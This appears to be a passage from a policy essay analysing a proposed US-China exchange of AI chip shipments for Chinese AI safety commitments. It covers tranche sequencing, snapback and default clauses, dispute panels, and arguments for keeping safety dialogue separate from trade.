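Suppose China has done everything asked of it, but a new scandal or a new president ends the shipments when the third tranche is due. China still has 100,000 H200s that Washington cannot take back. It can also repeal its licensing rule and publish any models it held back.

If the exchange stopped, China could not recover everything it had given up. The United States would already have the test results. Chinese developers would have withheld their strongest models from open release for six months, and Brookings notes that they rely on open release to embed their models in other countries' systems. Customers who chose other models in the meantime might not return. If Beijing had already delivered the register of chip locations, it would have received nothing in return for it.

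China, like Washington, can lose what it has already given up if the other side stops. If each step earns one tranche, that loss is at most one step. This limit protects China only if Beijing gives up about as much at each step. Suppose a deal required a full list of China's data centres at the outset and eased controls in return over two years. If Washington stopped after two tranches, China would have disclosed everything and received only part of what it was promised. Steps that Beijing can reverse, such as a licensing rule, should therefore come early, and permanent disclosures should come late or earn larger tranches.

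Delivering chips in advance would shift more of the risk to the United States. If Washington sent the first tranche before China did anything, China would always be one tranche ahead, and a stop after the second would leave it with 100,000 chips for a single step. Every figure in the table of American losses would rise by 50,000, capped at the full 400,000. That increase is modest when detection is quick. Sending one tranche in advance would also address China's doubt about a change of president, while putting far fewer chips at risk than delivering everything at the start.

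China would be much worse off with rented compute. If Washington cut off access after two quarters, Chinese firms would keep the models they had trained but immediately lose the other benefits. The 125,000 chip-years that make renting attractive to Americans are also why a Chinese negotiator would insist on hardware, or on much more rented compute than Washington would like to offer.

If American law held American laboratories to the same safety duties as Chinese ones, Beijing would have a benefit that continued even if chip shipments stopped. Washington could then respond to Chinese cheating by easing those duties as well as by stopping shipments, though easing them would make everyone less safe.

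China could also punish a broken American promise by ending its pause on mineral export curbs, which it can do as easily as BIS can end a pause of its own. China extended the pause while it waited to see how Washington enforced the new chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

### Restoring the controls

Snapback clauses restore restrictions after a breach, but their effect depends on what happens if officials do nothing. The suspended affiliates rule offers a model because it will return automatically unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extends the suspension (BIS, 2025). BIS could write every easing of controls this way. An administration reluctant to accuse China would then have to renew the concession in public instead of quietly failing to punish a breach, which was the weakness of the missile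 sanctions in the 1990s, although officials can still fall into the habit of renewing.

The same default can hurt China through neglect. BIS is short of staff, and a shipment could lapse because nobody had processed the paperwork. The exchange could use different defaults for different goods. Washington can't recover chips once they ship, so shipments would stop if it took no action. It can cut off rented compute later, so that service would continue unless an American official objected in writing.

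Conditional export controls, which loosen limits for products or buyers that meet a stated condition, are a useful source for the detailed terms. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed cutting the number of H100-class chips that a firm in certain countries could buy each year without a licence from 1,700 to 200, unless the chips carried certified security features. BIS has since repealed the rules the proposal would have amended, but its legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, still stands. There is also a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted data from its normal limits if exporters encrypted it to a set standard, and the big American cloud companies built services to meet it.

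A deal with China could borrow two clauses from Burga's draft rule. One requires exporters to tell BIS immediately if they learn that someone has defeated a chip's security features, and the other lets BIS then revoke the certificate for that chip model. Revocation stops further sales but does not affect chips already delivered. Chips that need a renewable operating licence to run at full speed would close that gap, because access to them could be cut off after delivery, much as with rented chips. Burga rejects this for China, arguing that a determined state could get around any such mechanism. Beijing would also reject it as the back door it has been warning about.

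Someone also has to decide that a breach has happened. The UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the Iran nuclear deal let any party to the deal report serious non-compliance, and UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but China and Russia refused to accept that they were legally in force.

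A chip deal could avoid that problem, because Washington would control the goods and could withhold them without China's agreement. An international body would add little here. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a shared list of controlled countries, with an international authority issuing the licences, and finds it hard to protect such a scheme against a member that later decides to break it.

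A joint panel would still be useful for telling accidents from cheating. Suppose someone anonymously publishes the weights of a Chinese model above the threshold, and Beijing says they were stolen. Washington could immediately hold back the next tranche, for one quarter at most, while American, Chinese and neutral experts examined the files. Shipments would resume if Beijing had removed the model from Chinese hosting sites and pursued those responsible, and end if it had done nothing. A smaller breach, such as a late incident report, might delay shipments by a month, so Washington would not have to choose between ignoring it and wrecking the agreement.

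The loss formula should include the time this takes. If detection takes three months and the argument another six, and shipments continue throughout, Washington loses 150,000 chips instead of 50,000. That is a strong reason to stop shipments while a dispute is open. Each unfounded complaint would then delay one tranche, so if the panel rejects a complaint, China should receive the delayed tranche together with the next one.

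### The case for keeping chips out of the talks

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander oppose such an exchange. In their July 2026 Brookings article, they say Washington should not even contemplate a "transactional quid pro quo", such as Mallaby's proposal to offer better chips in return for limits on China's open-source models. They want experts from both governments to meet regularly and share ways of testing models and reducing risks. The two sides would then act in parallel, each because it saw a reason to and not in return for concessions. Talks on export controls could go ahead separately. McGuire, who disagrees with them about the controls themselves, agrees on this point.

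Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, reaches the same conclusion because AI risk crosses borders whatever happens to trade. She thinks trust is unrealistic and that each side should aim to know what the other fears and is doing about it. If the two sides shared that information in exchange for chips, every dispute over chips would put the sharing at risk.

The events of November give this some support. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted that the dialogue would survive the scandal and the tighter controls likely to follow. A week later the presidents discussed human control of military AI despite the new limits on rented compute. He also noted that a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator had just published a report on frontier AI, without being offered chips in exchange, that assessed risks much as Western researchers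 do. But it is unclear whether the planned November session took place, so the separate track has not yet been shown to produce detailed work while the trade fight goes on.

Separate tracks should work better for anything both governments would do anyway. Brookings observes that when Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, their officials negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not whether either side would comply. Incident warnings and exchanges of test methods are similar. Washington benefits from hearing quickly about a runaway Chinese model even during a dispute over smuggled chips, so it would be foolish to let a snapback clause close that channel.

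MacCarthy and Schonander expect hard limits, such as red lines and release limits, only after a long period of building confidence. They would leave restrictions on open-source models out of the talks because Beijing would see them as a way to hold China back. Their dialogue would therefore not ask for limits on open release, the promise that outsiders could check most easily. A Chinese developer that wins users by giving its models away would lose some of those users under a release limit, and sharing test methods would not make up for the loss. Beijing might still impose a release limit for its own reasons, but it has much less reason to accept training limits without getting something in return.

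Offering chips may not be enough either. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student essay, draws on the political scientist William Norris's idea that economic pressure works only when the demand is small enough for the target to meet. The same probably applies to inducements. China might accept a release rule in exchange for fifty thousand H200s a quarter, but it would not slow its national AI programme for them.

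The governments could combine the two approaches by signing two agreements. One would cover incident warnings and technical exchanges, make no reference to chips, and continue whatever happened to trade. The other would cover release limits, with tranches and a snapback. This would address Thorbecke's worry that a trade dispute could shut down the safety channel, but not her objection to bartering over such risks at all. The two agreements would be hard to keep apart while Bessent runs both the AI talks and the trade talks. If the tariff truce lapses in January 2027, that will be the first test of whether the incident channel can work during a trade dispute.
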